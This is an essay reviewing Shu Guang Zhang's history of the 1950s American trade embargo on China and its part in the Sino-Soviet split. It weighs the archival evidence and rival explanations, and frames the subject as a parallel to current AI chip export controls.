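# Zhang Shu Guang's "Economic Cold War" as a lesson for AI chip controls on China

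## What was the American embargo on China, and what did Zhang set out to study?

In December 1950, while American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in the Korean War, the United States banned trade with the People's Republic of China. The embargo lasted until 1971, and for some of those years the United States also got its allies to restrict exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. In *Economic Cold War* (2001), the historian Shu Guang Zhang studied the embargo up to 1963 from both the American and the Chinese side. He argued that it drove China to ask the Soviet Union for more help than the Soviets would give, and that the resulting quarrel helped end their alliance.

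People are discussing the embargo again because of the American chip controls, which since October 2022 have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry report that think tanks in both countries draw the parallel, and that Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on the part of the Cold War system that the allies built for China. The embargo is awkward to use as a comparison because the American ban was total, the allied one was partial, and the allies dropped their extra restrictions on China fourteen years before the Americans lifted their ban.

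### Why Washington first chose light controls

By early 1949 the Communists were winning the Chinese civil war, and American officials had to decide how to trade with them. Their answer was NSC 41, a paper of the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defense policy. President Truman approved it on March 3. Richard Gray writes in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, the best recent account, that the main aim was to keep China from "becoming an adjunct of Soviet power", and that officials thought trade with Japan and the West could help. They expected the Chinese to fear exploitation by the Soviet Union and to want other trading partners. The Soviet occupation in Manchuria was already causing tension, and nobody knew how much Moscow would do for China's economic plans.

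The drafters gave four reasons against severe restrictions. The allies probably wouldn't join in, and the controls wouldn't work without the British in particular. Pressure from abroad might rally the Chinese behind their new government. Japan, then under American occupation, would lose Chinese trade and depend even more on the United States. Finally, a severe policy would leave Washington little to negotiate with and push China closer to the Soviets. Gray considers this last reason the most important, and it also matters most for Zhang's book.

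In practice, "light controls" meant export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. Kailai Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s* describes two lists of goods. The 1A list held goods of direct military use, and the government refused every application to sell them to China. The 1B list held capital goods with several uses, which an exporter could sell once officials had confirmed that the buyer was civilian. Anything else could go to China without a license.

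The British thought even this went too far. When an American official came to London in the summer of 1949 to promote the lists, he met a "cool" reception, according to a press report in the State Department's files. The record of a Washington meeting (1949) between the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, and the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, shows that in September Bevin agreed to block 1A goods but promised only to look again at 1B. According to the historian Frank Cain, Bevin was reluctant because he feared that the Chinese would take a ban on 1B goods as a threat of sanctions, and that Hong Kong, a British colony, would suffer for it.

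Truman was already losing patience with the policy. Acheson (1949), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation With President Truman*, noted that the president brought NSC 41 to a cabinet meeting on September 16 and called it out of date. The policy still remained in place for another year. Early in 1950 Acheson wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Commerce (Sawyer)*, that a newer paper on Asia, NSC 48/2, had reaffirmed NSC 41's principles. He also asked for controls on China for every 1B item that the United States denied or restricted to the Soviet Union. So before the Korean War began, the policy was moving towards treating the two countries alike on capital goods while leaving ordinary trade alone.

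### The Korean War and the total ban

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950. Four days later, by Huang's account, the State Department required two American oil companies to stop shipping petroleum to China, although officials had until then classed it as non-strategic. On July 20 the Commerce Department revoked the licenses for 1B goods. By November Philip Jessup was calling the policy a "virtual embargo" in *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup) to the Executive Secretary* and proposing to retire NSC 41 for good. His stated reason was that NSC 48/2 was flexible enough to allow either light controls or an embargo. That may be true, but it doesn't address the warning about pushing China towards Moscow.

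Some officials still had doubts. Gray quotes Troy Perkins of the State Department's China office, who wrote that same month that the controls so far did not amount to all-out economic warfare. Perkins thought an embargo by the United States alone would have only a "marginal effect", and he worried about the strain on the British in Hong Kong and the French in Indochina.

Chinese troops had by then entered the war, which led Washington to impose the embargo. On December 3 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for every export to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. On December 16 the government froze Chinese assets in the United States and banned imports from China, and Beijing seized American assets in return. According to the CIA's *U.S. Mechanisms for the Control of Exports and of Transshipments*, every shipment to China, direct or indirect, needed a license, and the policy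 was to deny all applications.

The embargo met little resistance in the United States. Huang describes a shipping line president who stopped carrying rubber and steel to China in November 1950, before the ban, even though the State Department had assured him the cargoes were legal.

The United States restricted trade with the Soviet Union less than trade with China. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policies and Programs in the Economic Field*, a 1951 draft policy, prohibited all exports to China and North Korea but allowed exports to the Soviet Union and its European satellites under license. This looks odd, since the Soviet Union was the stronger enemy and, unlike China, had nuclear weapons. Alan Dobson, who has written on the Truman administration's embargo policy, attributes the total bans more to moral, political and ideological considerations than to any calculation of what each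 side gained from trade.

### CoCom, ChinCom and the China differential

An American ban would have limited effect if China could buy the same machine from Britain or Belgium. The United States could address this through CoCom, the committee in which it and its allies agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. They formed it in November 1949, and it started work in January 1950. CoCom was not based on a treaty, as Galeev and Sastry point out, so each member had to enforce the lists itself.

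The war made other countries more willing to listen to Washington. In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended that all members embargo military materials to China, and Congress tied American aid to cooperation through the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act. Trade restrictions were already affecting China before either step. According to Gray, a Communist Party finance commission reported in January 1951 that the United States and Japan had seized $27 million worth of goods, and that the fate of more than $100 million worth from Western Europe was uncertain.

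In 1952 the CoCom members approved a second, longer list for China. The gap between it and the Soviet list became known as the China differential. The Americans also wanted a separate organization for the Far East, but Britain, France and Canada objected. The two sides compromised on ChinCom, a China committee under CoCom, with Japan as a member of both. Under what Gray calls "intense pressure" from the American Secretary of Defense, Japan went further than the other members and promised to follow the American embargo lists as well.

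A CIA copy of the *Consolidated China Special List* (1955) shows the kinds of goods the extra restrictions covered. Its headings include metalworking machinery and chemical, petroleum, electrical, power-generating, general industrial and transport equipment, which a poor country needs to industrialize.

Cain puts the China list at 400 items and the European list at 200 in his review of a later book by Zhang, part of the set of reviews that Yafeng Xia (2017) introduced in *H-Diplo Roundtable XVIII, 27 on Beijing's Economic Statecraft during the Cold War*. The figures are round, Cain doesn't date them, and the governments kept revising their lists. In the same passage, he also says China joined the embargoed countries in 1949, a year before CoCom added it. His count probably supports only the rough claim that the China list was something like twice as long.

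### How the embargo eroded

The Korean armistice of July 1953 removed most allies' reason for going along with the controls, but Washington decided to keep them. President Eisenhower approved a new policy paper, NSC 152/2, within days of the armistice. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on it quotes the justification for treating China differently: "Communist China is a military aggressor." John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, told American embassies to press for the controls to stay, but admitted that the major allies would be less and less willing. By March 1954, the National Security Council's *United States and Free World Controls Over Transactions with Communist China* raised the question of how hard, if at all, the United States should push other countries if China committed no further aggression.

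Japan forced the question first. The Council had estimated that China took 18 percent of Japan's exports and supplied 25 percent of its imports. Those must be figures from before the embargo, since Gray puts the whole trade in 1952 at $4.4 million. In November 1953 Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith told the Council, according to a second *Editorial Note* from the State Department, that it would have to accept a considerable revival of this trade unless it was prepared to pay for Japan's economy and defense. This was the third reason in NSC 41, four years on. In March 1954 the Council agreed to let Japan relax its controls gradually to the ChinCom level, as the State Department's record of the meeting shows. (Cain has Japan secretly going lower, towards the shorter European list, which is more than the Council approved on that occasion.)

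The European allies were harder to keep behind the policy. They saw no moral or political case for treating China worse than other Communist countries, Huang writes, and British and Japanese businessmen hoped to win back a market they remembered as large. But South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines supported the differential, and American intelligence analysts warned that the United States would lose prestige in those countries if it ended.

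In 1957, Britain dropped the differential and applied to China the same list that it applied to the Soviet Union, and other members followed. That June, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the allies were treating collective security as a commercial matter. They also said the differential was meant "to retard [China's] industrial growth" and the military power that would come of it. Gray rightly calls this a clear departure from the thinking before Korea. The aim in 1949 had been to keep China away from Moscow, and the stated reason in 1953 was Chinese aggression, but by 1957 the military wanted to slow China's industrial growth. Judging whether the embargo worked requires specifying which of these aims is meant.

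After that the ban was mostly an American one. According to Gray, British trade with China grew from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970, and Japan's reached $454.3 million by 1965. China and Japan had suspended trade relations after Japan's prime minister visited Taiwan in 1957 and someone trampled a Chinese flag at an exhibition in Nagasaki, and their trade did not return to its earlier level until 1963.

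Eisenhower doubted the embargo because he thought trade might draw China away from Moscow. Dulles and most of the cabinet thought pressure would split the two sooner, and Eisenhower didn't insist on a change. Huang blames much of the delay in ending the embargo on Congress, where members of both parties opposed any softening towards Beijing, and on a public that saw trade with China as trade with the enemy. Some businessmen asked for a review after 1957, but the Chinese market seemed too small for them to push hard. President Nixon lifted the embargo in 1971 as part of his opening to China. American trade with China then rose from $12.9 million in 1972 to $4.8 billion in 1980.

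### Zhang and his book

When *Economic Cold War* came out, Zhang was a professor of American history and international relations at the University of Maryland and had already written on the Korean War and on Chinese-American confrontations in the 1950s. He later became rector of the City University of Macau. In 2014 he published *Beijing's Economic Statecraft during the Cold War*, which covers China's own use of trade and aid up to 1991. This is the book Cain was reviewing.

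*Economic Cold War* begins by asking why governments impose sanctions and whether they work. Most scholars of sanctions had concluded that they tend to fail. Zhang thought it worth studying the target country, which he could do because archives in China, Russia, the United States and Britain had recently released documents. Historians can learn from American files what officials hoped the embargo would do to China, but they need Chinese files to find out whether Beijing changed its plans because of it.

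The book's chapters alternate between the American and Chinese sides. Zhang begins with how Washington built the embargo between 1949 and 1953, then spends two chapters on Beijing's experience of the same years. He returns to American efforts to maintain the embargo from 1953 to 1955, then to Chinese efforts to counter it until the end of 1957. He then covers the collapse of the allied controls and of Sino-Soviet economic cooperation, and the last chapter follows the split between Beijing and Moscow, and Washington's response to it, up to 1963. An appendix gives Chinese trade statistics from 1950 to 1980. Throughout, he examines how each side perceived the other and the habits of thought particular to each culture, because he doesn't think a model of governments rationally weighing gains and losses explains enough.

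Zhang's publisher quotes favorable reviews of the book. The *American Historical Review* called it "an outstanding work of contemporary history", and the *Russian Review* praised its research on American and British diplomacy. Zhang answers the question about sanctions with a qualified yes. He found that they may have little or no immediate effect and that their larger effects may come later and indirectly, in this case partly through Beijing's quarrel with Moscow over aid.

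## How did the embargo affect Beijing's ties with Moscow, according to Zhang?

Zhang argues that the embargo first tied China more closely to the Soviet Union and later helped to drive the two apart. Because China could buy less from the West, it depended on Soviet machinery, credit and experts. It asked for more of them than Moscow thought feasible, and each side came to resent the other. Their economic cooperation broke down between 1957 and 1960, which contributed to the Sino-Soviet split, the collapse of the alliance around 1960. The first effect is the one warned of in NSC 41, and the second is closer to what Dulles hoped pressure would do.

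This short version of the argument comes from the publisher's summary of Zhang's book, not the book itself. Many of the accompanying figures come from Gray, who took some from Zhang and some from the CIA. A few look different in the original documents.

### Lost trade and dependence on Moscow

Gray gives the non-communist share of China's trade as 71 percent in 1950 and 26 percent in 1954, using CIA figures. An intelligence estimate from the time, the CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* (1955), has nearly the same shares and also the dollar values:

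| Year | Trade with Soviet bloc ($ million) | Trade with other countries ($ million) | Share of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 282 | 800 | 74% |
| 1951 | 1,319 | 845 | 39% |
| 1952 | 1,280 | 500 | 28% |
| 1953 | 1,615 | 585 | 27% |
| 1954 | 1,650 | 550 | 25% |

The share fell by two thirds, but the trade fell by less than one third. In 1951, the first full year of the American ban, the trade rose a little. If it had stayed at $800 million until 1954, its share would still have dropped to about a third, because trade with the Soviet bloc grew almost sixfold. Soviet military equipment accounted for much of the jump in bloc trade in 1951, when China was fighting in Korea.

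The percentages therefore make the embargo look more powerful than it was. The CIA's analysts thought China had begun turning to the Soviet bloc before the controls, and that the controls sped up the shift. They still put the cost to China at roughly $200 million a year, from lost markets, higher prices and longer transport routes. With that money, China could have imported 50 percent more of the capital goods it badly needed.

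Gray cites Chinese estimates from Zhang that the Soviet Union alone accounted for 54.8 percent of China's trade in 1952 and 1.03 percent in 1970. The CIA's figure for 1952 is higher, at 72 percent, because it covers the whole Soviet bloc. The 1970 figure comes a decade after the split, so it reflects the result of the split and isn't evidence of what caused it.

China looked for other trading partners. Zhang (2007), in *Constructing 'Peaceful Coexistence'*, says Premier Zhou Enlai told his foreign ministry in August 1954 that Western Europe needed a large foreign market and that trade could help defeat the embargo. Cain's review in Xia's roundtable mentions a Polish ship that waited off the Indonesian coast to load rubber for China in small lots. But China couldn't get the equipment for heavy industry this way. Stalin told Zhou in 1952, "There is but one source - the USSR." China also copied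 Soviet economic policy, which Xiaoming Zhang's review of *Beijing's Economic Statecraft during the Cold War, 1949-1991* describes as at least partly a response to the embargo.

### What China asked for

Zhang's claim that Beijing wanted more than Moscow thought feasible needs Soviet evidence, because it is about Soviet thinking. Warren Cohen, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic History*, admired its Chinese sources but thought Zhang used the American, British and Soviet ones "to less striking effect". But the *Minutes of Conversation between I.V. Stalin and Zhou Enlai* (1952), a Soviet document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, supports Zhang on this point.

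Zhou had come to Moscow with a draft of China's first Five-Year Plan, which provided for 147 new industrial enterprises, not counting arms factories. China wanted to order 7.7 billion rubles' worth of goods for civilian industry and 4.5 billion for the military, and to borrow 4 billion. Stalin replied, "We cannot give four billion." He said the difficulty was whether Soviet industry could make that much equipment, not the money, and he asked for two months to work it out.

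Gray oversimplifies in reporting that Stalin worried about the burden on the Soviet Union and urged China to lower its growth projections from 20 to 15 percent. In the Soviet minutes, Stalin recommended 15 percent for overall growth and 20 percent for the yearly plans. Zhou (1952), in *Report, Zhou Enlai to Chairman Mao [Zedong] and the Central Committee*, understood him to mean 15 percent a year for construction and 20 percent for industrial production. The two records don't quite agree, but the 20 percent figure appears in both, and Stalin's stated reason is that a plan should leave something in reserve. He may also have had Soviet costs in mind. By Zhou's account, he called the planned Chinese air force too small, but then called the order for 5,500 aircraft excessive and hard to supply.

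The embargo came up when Stalin and Zhou discussed rubber. Stalin wanted 15,000 to 20,000 tons of natural rubber a year from China, since Britain was keeping its supply to itself. Zhou promised to try, but warned that the blockade might prevent China from delivering it all. Stalin agreed to soften the wording of the agreement, but said the Soviet Union would send fewer trucks if the rubber fell short. He also preferred payment in American dollars, which China could hardly earn while the United States banned Chinese goods. This is probably the clearest case of the embargo directly complicating the two countries' dealings.

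Zhou told Mao that the Soviet leaders were positive about helping with the plan, and Beijing and Moscow were not yet quarrelling. By January 1955 the CIA's analysts suspected some friction, writing that China "probably has pressed" for more aid than Moscow was willing to give. They considered the friction a minor factor in the alliance and expected more trade with the West to reduce it. Their reasoning resembles Zhang's, but he gives the friction much more weight.

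### Resentment on both sides

The Soviet Union gave China a great deal of economic help. Gray counts 166 industrial enterprises between 1953 and 1957, and ten loans worth 1.274 billion rubles. *Sino-Soviet Economic Relations* (1958), a French paper for NATO, reports that an April 1956 agreement raised the number of promised factories from 156 to 211. The counts differ, perhaps because some include plants not yet built.

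The size of the loans is less certain. The French officials found only two announced economic credits, totaling $430 million, but China's finance minister said in 1957 that all Soviet lending came to about $2.1 billion. The officials concluded that a little over half of this, or possibly more, was military. Gray's total is about $320 million at the officials' exchange rate, so it probably leaves out most of the military lending.

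The credit then ran out. Foreign loans in the Chinese budget fell from $663 million in 1955 to $47 million in 1956 and $9 million in 1957. The 1955 figure was unusually high because the Soviets handed over military goods at Port Arthur, their naval base in China, and charged them to China as a loan. Soviet machinery kept arriving, but China now had to pay for it with exports, mostly from farms that were struggling to feed a growing population.

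Some Chinese officials also resented the debt. In June 1957 Long Yun, vice-president of the National Defense Council, complained publicly that it was unreasonable for China to bear the whole cost of fighting the Americans in Korea. He pointed out that the United States had forgiven some of its wartime allies' debts, and estimated that China would need more than ten years to repay Moscow.

In the passage where he draws on Zhang, Gray adds that Moscow delayed orders of military equipment and vetoed help with several projects, including an aluminum factory in Guizhou and a steel plant in Wuhan. The French paper describes a blast furnace operating in Wuhan by 1958 with help from 200 industrial concerns, so if this was the same plant, the veto did not end the project. Gray also quotes Zhou Enlai, who told a State Council meeting on October 11, 1956 that China would go on seeking Soviet aid but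 should "get rid of the illusion of relying" on it.

China kept asking the Soviet Union for more under Khrushchev, Stalin's successor. According to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, the Chinese leader Chen Yun asked him to increase the capacity of the equipment for a power station from 350,000 to 950,000 kilowatts. Khrushchev promised only that the Soviet leadership would consider the request.

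The Soviets had complaints of their own. The French estimated that China took 40 percent of Soviet machinery exports and about 8 percent of output in certain branches of heavy industry. The Soviet Union was still a net importer of such equipment and might have preferred to keep it for use at home. In return it got many goods it didn't much need, such as hog bristles and tea. It also charged China less than cost for freight on the Trans-Siberian railway.

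Mao's grievances against Moscow went beyond aid. In *New Evidence on the Emerging Disputes between Beijing and Moscow* (Zhang and Chen), a set of Chinese documents that Zhang helped to translate, Mao complained that Moscow had once suspected him of being a "half-hearted Tito", after the Yugoslav leader who defied Stalin. He said the suspicion lifted only when China went to war in Korea. If he was right, the decision that brought on the full embargo also improved his standing with Stalin, which makes it hard to credit the embargo alone for the closeness of the early 1950s.

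### The end of cooperation

Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, told the East German leadership that Moscow had offered to withdraw its specialists from China in 1956 and 1958. He wrote that Beijing asked for them to stay both times, even though it had complained about some of them. This is one side's account, given to an ally during a dispute, but it fits Zhang's picture of a Chinese government that was unhappy with Soviet help and still wanted more of it.

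In July 1960 Moscow recalled all its specialists from China, about 1,500 people. Gray dates the recall to July 16, while the archive dates the Soviet note to July 18. Soviet officials gave their reasons in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960). They accused the Chinese of pressing political tracts on the specialists, spying on them, ignoring their advice and burning their recommendations, but did not complain that China had asked for too much.

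That counts against an economic explanation, although governments don't always give their real reasons in diplomatic notes. Eighteen months earlier, the French officials had sensibly guessed that economic difficulties could explain a future break only if diplomatic or ideological friction arose too, and by 1960 there was plenty of such friction. The publisher writes that disagreements over aid "contributed to" the collapse, which is consistent with friction also being a cause.

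China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told the Soviet ambassador that the withdrawal was "hurting the friendship between the two countries". Zhou was angrier, saying in a speech reported in the party journal Hongqi (1965) that Khrushchev had "abruptly and perfidiously" torn up several hundred agreements and contracts and cut off important equipment. According to CIA figures in Gray, China's total trade fell from $4.3 billion in 1959 to $2.7 billion in 1962. When it recovered, the growth came from trade with non-communist countries.

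### The effects inside China

Zhang also argues that the embargo affected Chinese domestic politics. According to the publisher's summary, the sanctions "in part prompted" Mao's Anti-Rightist campaign and the Great Leap Forward.

The Anti-Rightist campaign began in 1957, after the Communist Party invited public criticism and received more than it wanted. The party branded roughly half a million people "rightists", many of them intellectuals, and dismissed them or sent them to labor camps. The Great Leap Forward followed in 1958. Mao wanted to industrialize China within a few years by merging farms into huge communes and using mass labor in place of scarce machinery, including in backyard furnaces meant to make steel. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that the villages needed, and famine followed. Most estimates put the deaths at about 15 million to 45 million.

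The French paper of 1958 suggests how the embargo could have helped cause the Great Leap. With Soviet credits exhausted, China had to export about 10 percent more every year to pay for machinery, and its farms couldn't keep up. The officials thought this was why Beijing had moved away from the Soviet model of big industrial plants since 1957. It was collectivizing agriculture almost completely and spreading small-scale, traditional production so that it could import less equipment. This was an extreme form of self-reliance, the policy of making at home what foreigners might withhold. If the embargo had left China with one main supplier, it helped make the end of that supplier's credit so serious.

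There are problems with putting much weight on it. The same officials thought China's trade with the West faced nearly the same difficulty as its trade with the Soviets, because China needed far more than it could pay for. Ending the embargo would have eased that shortage but not removed it. The allies also dropped their extra restrictions on China in 1957, so the pressure was falling just as both campaigns got going. Any influence probably came through the dependence and shortages of earlier years. The embargo did not require Mao's methods, and Zhou himself blamed the hardship of those years on natural disasters and "shortcomings and mistakes in our work", as well as on Khrushchev.

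The connection with the Anti-Rightist campaign is harder to see, since the party was punishing its domestic critics, but the campaign did add to the trouble with Moscow. A Soviet report from September 1959 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1959) criticized Beijing for airing the rightists' statements and never openly condemning their talk of "territorial claims on the USSR".

### Zhang's verdict on sanctions

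Zhang gives sanctions a qualified yes because of their indirect and long-term effects, which in the publisher's words "may be considerable" even where the immediate ones are slight. He is judging the size of these effects, not calling the embargo a success. By his account, it contributed to one of the worst famines in history as well as to the breakup of a hostile alliance.

According to the publisher, Zhang also thinks that sanctions can sometimes be a better choice than war, especially now that nuclear weapons exist, or than doing nothing. For China, this applies better to the years after 1953, because the United States was already fighting Chinese troops when it imposed the embargo.

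## Does the historical evidence support Zhang's argument?

The evidence supports a weaker version of Zhang's argument. China had already allied with the Soviet Union when the embargo began, so the embargo could only deepen a dependence Beijing had chosen. The embargo probably also added to the quarrel over aid, but later historians of the Sino-Soviet split give more weight to ideology and Mao's rivalry with Moscow.

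### The alliance came before the embargo

Mao announced on June 30, 1949 that China would "lean to one side" in the Cold War, meaning the Soviet side. China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance on February 14, 1950. Until the Korean War, the United States allowed most civilian trade with China under the light controls of NSC 41, and it didn't impose its total embargo until ten months after the treaty.

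Mao had other reasons for his choice. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, the Chinese shared an ideology with the Soviets and feared both the United States and a Japan revived under American patronage. They probably also feared that Stalin would put pressure on Manchuria, Xinjiang or Tibet unless they placated him. They did see the Soviet Union as their only possible source of aid, which is closer to Zhang's argument, but they held that view well over a year before the embargo.

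Mao may have been reacting to an embargo that he expected. Niu Jun, a Peking University historian who reviewed Zhang's later book in the roundtable that Xia introduced, thinks the decision to lean to one side did rest on economic necessity. He cites Mao telling Deng Xiaoping in July 1949 that China had to lean quickly to break the American blockade. (The ships closing China's ports that summer belonged to the Nationalists, who were losing the civil war.) But Niu also says Mao and Zhou were convinced that capitalist countries "had no choice" but to trade with China, because they wanted its raw materials and market. Leaders who believed that can't have been very afraid of a long embargo.

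A milder American policy might not have kept China and the Soviet Union apart either. In his history of the alliance's collapse, reviewed in the roundtable *The Sino-Soviet Split* (Xia, Mastny and colleagues, 2008), Lorenz Lüthi finds that there was never a chance of a rapprochement with the United States during the civil war, because the Communists didn't want one. Vojtech Mastny, one of the reviewers, notes that Stalin at first opposed a military alliance with China. Zhou later said that Stalin changed his mind when he heard that Britain had recognized the new Chinese government. Mastny finds this explanation plausible. If Zhou was right, a friendly gesture by a Western country helped to bring about the alliance.

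The alliance also helped bring about the embargo. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, the treaty startled American officials and did much to convince them that China was now a Soviet satellite. That greatly weakened NSC 41's case for using trade to keep China away from Moscow.

The trade figures suggest that the embargo then deepened China's dependence on the Soviet Union, but the Korean War makes it hard to tell by how much. China lost its American trade within about two months of entering the war. According to Niu, Zhang himself wrote in 2014 that the war greatly increased China's reliance on Moscow. China's army would have needed Soviet weapons to fight the Americans under any trade policy.

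### Ideology and rivalry

Zhang claims that disputes over aid helped to end the alliance, but there are strong rival explanations. Lüthi thinks ideology mattered most. He argues that as Mao became more radical and Khrushchev more pragmatic, they fell out over how to build a socialist economy, Khrushchev's repudiation of Stalin, and how to deal with the West. In Lüthi's account, Mao's beliefs and domestic political needs determined how he handled Moscow. Mastny concludes from the book that Mao chose to end the alliance and that this puzzled the Soviets.

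Danhui Li and Yafeng Xia, who have written their own history of the split, put more weight on a contest over who would lead the communist movement. In April 1960, after articles for the 90th anniversary of Lenin's birth had brought the disagreement into the open, Yang Shangkun, a senior Chinese party official, wrote in his diary that there seemed to be "two centers and two opinions". Moscow recalled its specialists three months later.

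These accounts conflict with Zhang's over what could have kept the alliance together. If Beijing's main complaint was too little aid, more aid should have helped. Khrushchev did promise much more in the mid-1950s, which Niu attributes to his need for Mao's support in a power struggle at home. Niu calls 1956 the honeymoon of the relationship, but the relationship broke down within four years. If Lüthi is right, more aid would not have reconciled Mao to Khrushchev's treatment of Stalin. A rival for leadership might even resent generous help, because it shows who the senior partner is. Zhang's defenders can answer that Soviet credit had almost run out by 1957, before relations became very bad, so the timing fits his account too.

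Niu also disputes part of Zhang's account of self-reliance. Zhang attributed Beijing's new emphasis on it in 1956 partly to anxiety about depending on the Soviet Union. Niu accepts that the anxiety existed but doesn't think it was enough to explain the change. He thinks Mao stressed self-reliance mainly to argue against colleagues who opposed his radical economic plans, and whom he saw as dogmatic followers of the Soviet model. If so, China began to move away from Soviet methods largely because of a dispute within its own leadership.

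Zhang wrote in his later book that, to Mao, China's "political interest had to prevail over its economic one". Niu considers this extremely important for understanding how Mao dealt with Soviet aid. It also fits poorly with an economic explanation of the split. A leader who put politics first could certainly have resented Moscow's stinginess, but he probably wouldn't have ended an alliance over it.

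The explanations can still be combined. One of the disputes Lüthi describes was over economic development, and the Great Leap Forward was part of it. China was short of credit and machinery, and Mao's way of coping was also an ideological challenge to Moscow.

Xia suggests another connection between the embargo and the split in his introduction to the reviews of Lüthi. The Soviet Union had helped create the postwar order and wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so it had reason to seek an understanding with the West. China was poor, excluded from the United Nations and under embargo, and in Xia's view it had "nothing to lose by seeking survival through confrontation". The embargo could then have helped cause the split by making China more hostile to the West than Moscow was, whatever happened to Soviet aid. This may be a better argument than Zhang's, although the embargo was only part of China's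 isolation. Xia also mentions the emphasis on struggle in Mao's philosophy.

### How much the embargo hurt China

Xin-zhu Chen's judgment that Japanese and West European trade made the embargo "all but a joke" seems to challenge Zhang's argument, but it describes the years after 1957 much better than the years before. According to *1950-1972 Trade Embargo*, a short online summary of Chen's work, the American and UN restrictions hurt the Chinese economy greatly, and China had to rely on the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union pulled out of its projects, China resolved "never again to become dependent upon any single foreign country". Chen and Zhang seem to agree about the early 1950s, when China's dependence on the Soviet Union grew.

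Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, scored 174 cases of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. They rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and counted 9 or more as a success. The embargo on China scored 2. They also scored the Soviet Union's sanctions on China after the Sino-Soviet split.

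| | American-led embargo, 1949–70 | Soviet sanctions, 1960–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy result (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution of sanctions (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Score (1–16) | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to China per year | $106 million | $287 million |
| Cost as share of China's GNP | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Outside assistance to China | Yes | No |

These numbers are rough. The CIA's 1955 estimate of the yearly cost of the Western controls was nearly twice as high. Hufbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores involve a good deal of judgment and rely heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions. But a high score would be hard to defend, and sanctions of this kind usually failed. The database has six entries for attempts to weaken a country's military that began between 1945 and 1969, including those against China, and none succeeded.

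The low score matters less for Zhang than it seems. Hufbauer and colleagues list the American goals as retaliation for the Communist takeover and for China's help to North Korea, and damage to China's military potential. Splitting the Sino-Soviet alliance isn't on the list, so the split couldn't raise the score. They also treat outside assistance as helping a country withstand sanctions. Zhang agrees that Soviet aid did this at first, but he thinks the two governments later fell out over it. The embargo should look like a failure by their method whether Zhang is right or the embargo had no effect on the alliance.

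This is why Zhang's claim is hard to refute. If China had given in by 1952, the embargo would have worked directly, and because China held out, he can say that it worked indirectly. He can explain the close alliance of the early 1950s by China's dependence on the Soviet Union, and the later break by the resentment that dependence caused. Because the argument is this flexible, it needs evidence of the intermediate steps, especially Soviet refusals of requests China made because of the embargo. Stalin's refusal of the loan Zhou requested in 1952 is the best documented, but the loan was for rapid industrialization, which China would have wanted even without the embargo.

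Other communist countries offer a partial test of Zhang's argument. North Korea, North Vietnam and Cuba faced long American sanctions, and Hufbauer and colleagues record outside assistance to each, but none broke with Moscow as China did. Yugoslavia fell out with Stalin in 1948, before CoCom existed. So dependence under an embargo doesn't reliably split an alliance, and communist governments could quarrel with Moscow without one. Zhang could reply that Moscow could afford to support Cuba but not a country of China's size. That's reasonable, but it makes China's size and ambitions at least as important as the embargo.

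### Did Washington want the split?

A wedge strategy tries to divide an opposing alliance, by favours or by pressure. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued that Eisenhower and Dulles followed one based on pressure. An important piece of evidence is Eisenhower's meeting with the British and French prime ministers in Bermuda in December 1953. A State Department editorial note confirms that they discussed Sino-Soviet relations and the restrictions on trade with China. Dulles argued there that maximum pressure would make China demand more from the Soviet Union than the Soviets could provide, and so increase the strain between them. He thought this would work better than treating Beijing kindly.

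This is almost exactly Zhang's argument, made more than six years before Moscow recalled its specialists. It helps Zhang a little with the problem of refutation, since Dulles couldn't have been fitting a story to an outcome he already knew. But Dulles could have correctly predicted that the alliance would break for the wrong reason.

Other American officials had thought along these lines before Dulles. According to a 2017 summary of Gordon Chang's book *Friends and Enemies*, American and British officials disagreed during Truman's presidency about how best to divide China from the Soviet Union. The British favoured a softer approach, and the disagreement nearly divided the two allies. According to the State Department's record, Dulles told the National Security Council in February 1954 that Moscow couldn't simply give Beijing orders. He said the Soviets treated China as a partner, which they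 sometimes had to restrain "by persuasion and by economic pressures".

It is therefore fair to call the split unintended by many of the embargo's supporters, but not by Dulles, who wanted it. Eisenhower doubted that pressure was the way to get it, and Truman's officials and the Joint Chiefs had supported the controls for other reasons.

American aims changed again after the alliance broke down. Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, argues that the Kennedy administration cared more about exploiting the split than widening it. The administration didn't want the two countries to reconcile, but it hoped Moscow would keep enough influence over China to restrain it, whereas Dulles had wanted to break that influence.

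The split also had results that the wedge strategy was not meant to produce. China did not turn to the United States for another decade. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, after the Soviets had withdrawn their help with the program.

### China without the embargo

Zhang is wrong about the split if China and the Soviet Union would have fallen out about as soon and as badly had Washington kept to light controls. Either China would still have asked Moscow for nearly as much aid and Moscow would have refused nearly as much of it, or the quarrel over aid would have been milder but ideology and rivalry would have broken the alliance just as soon.

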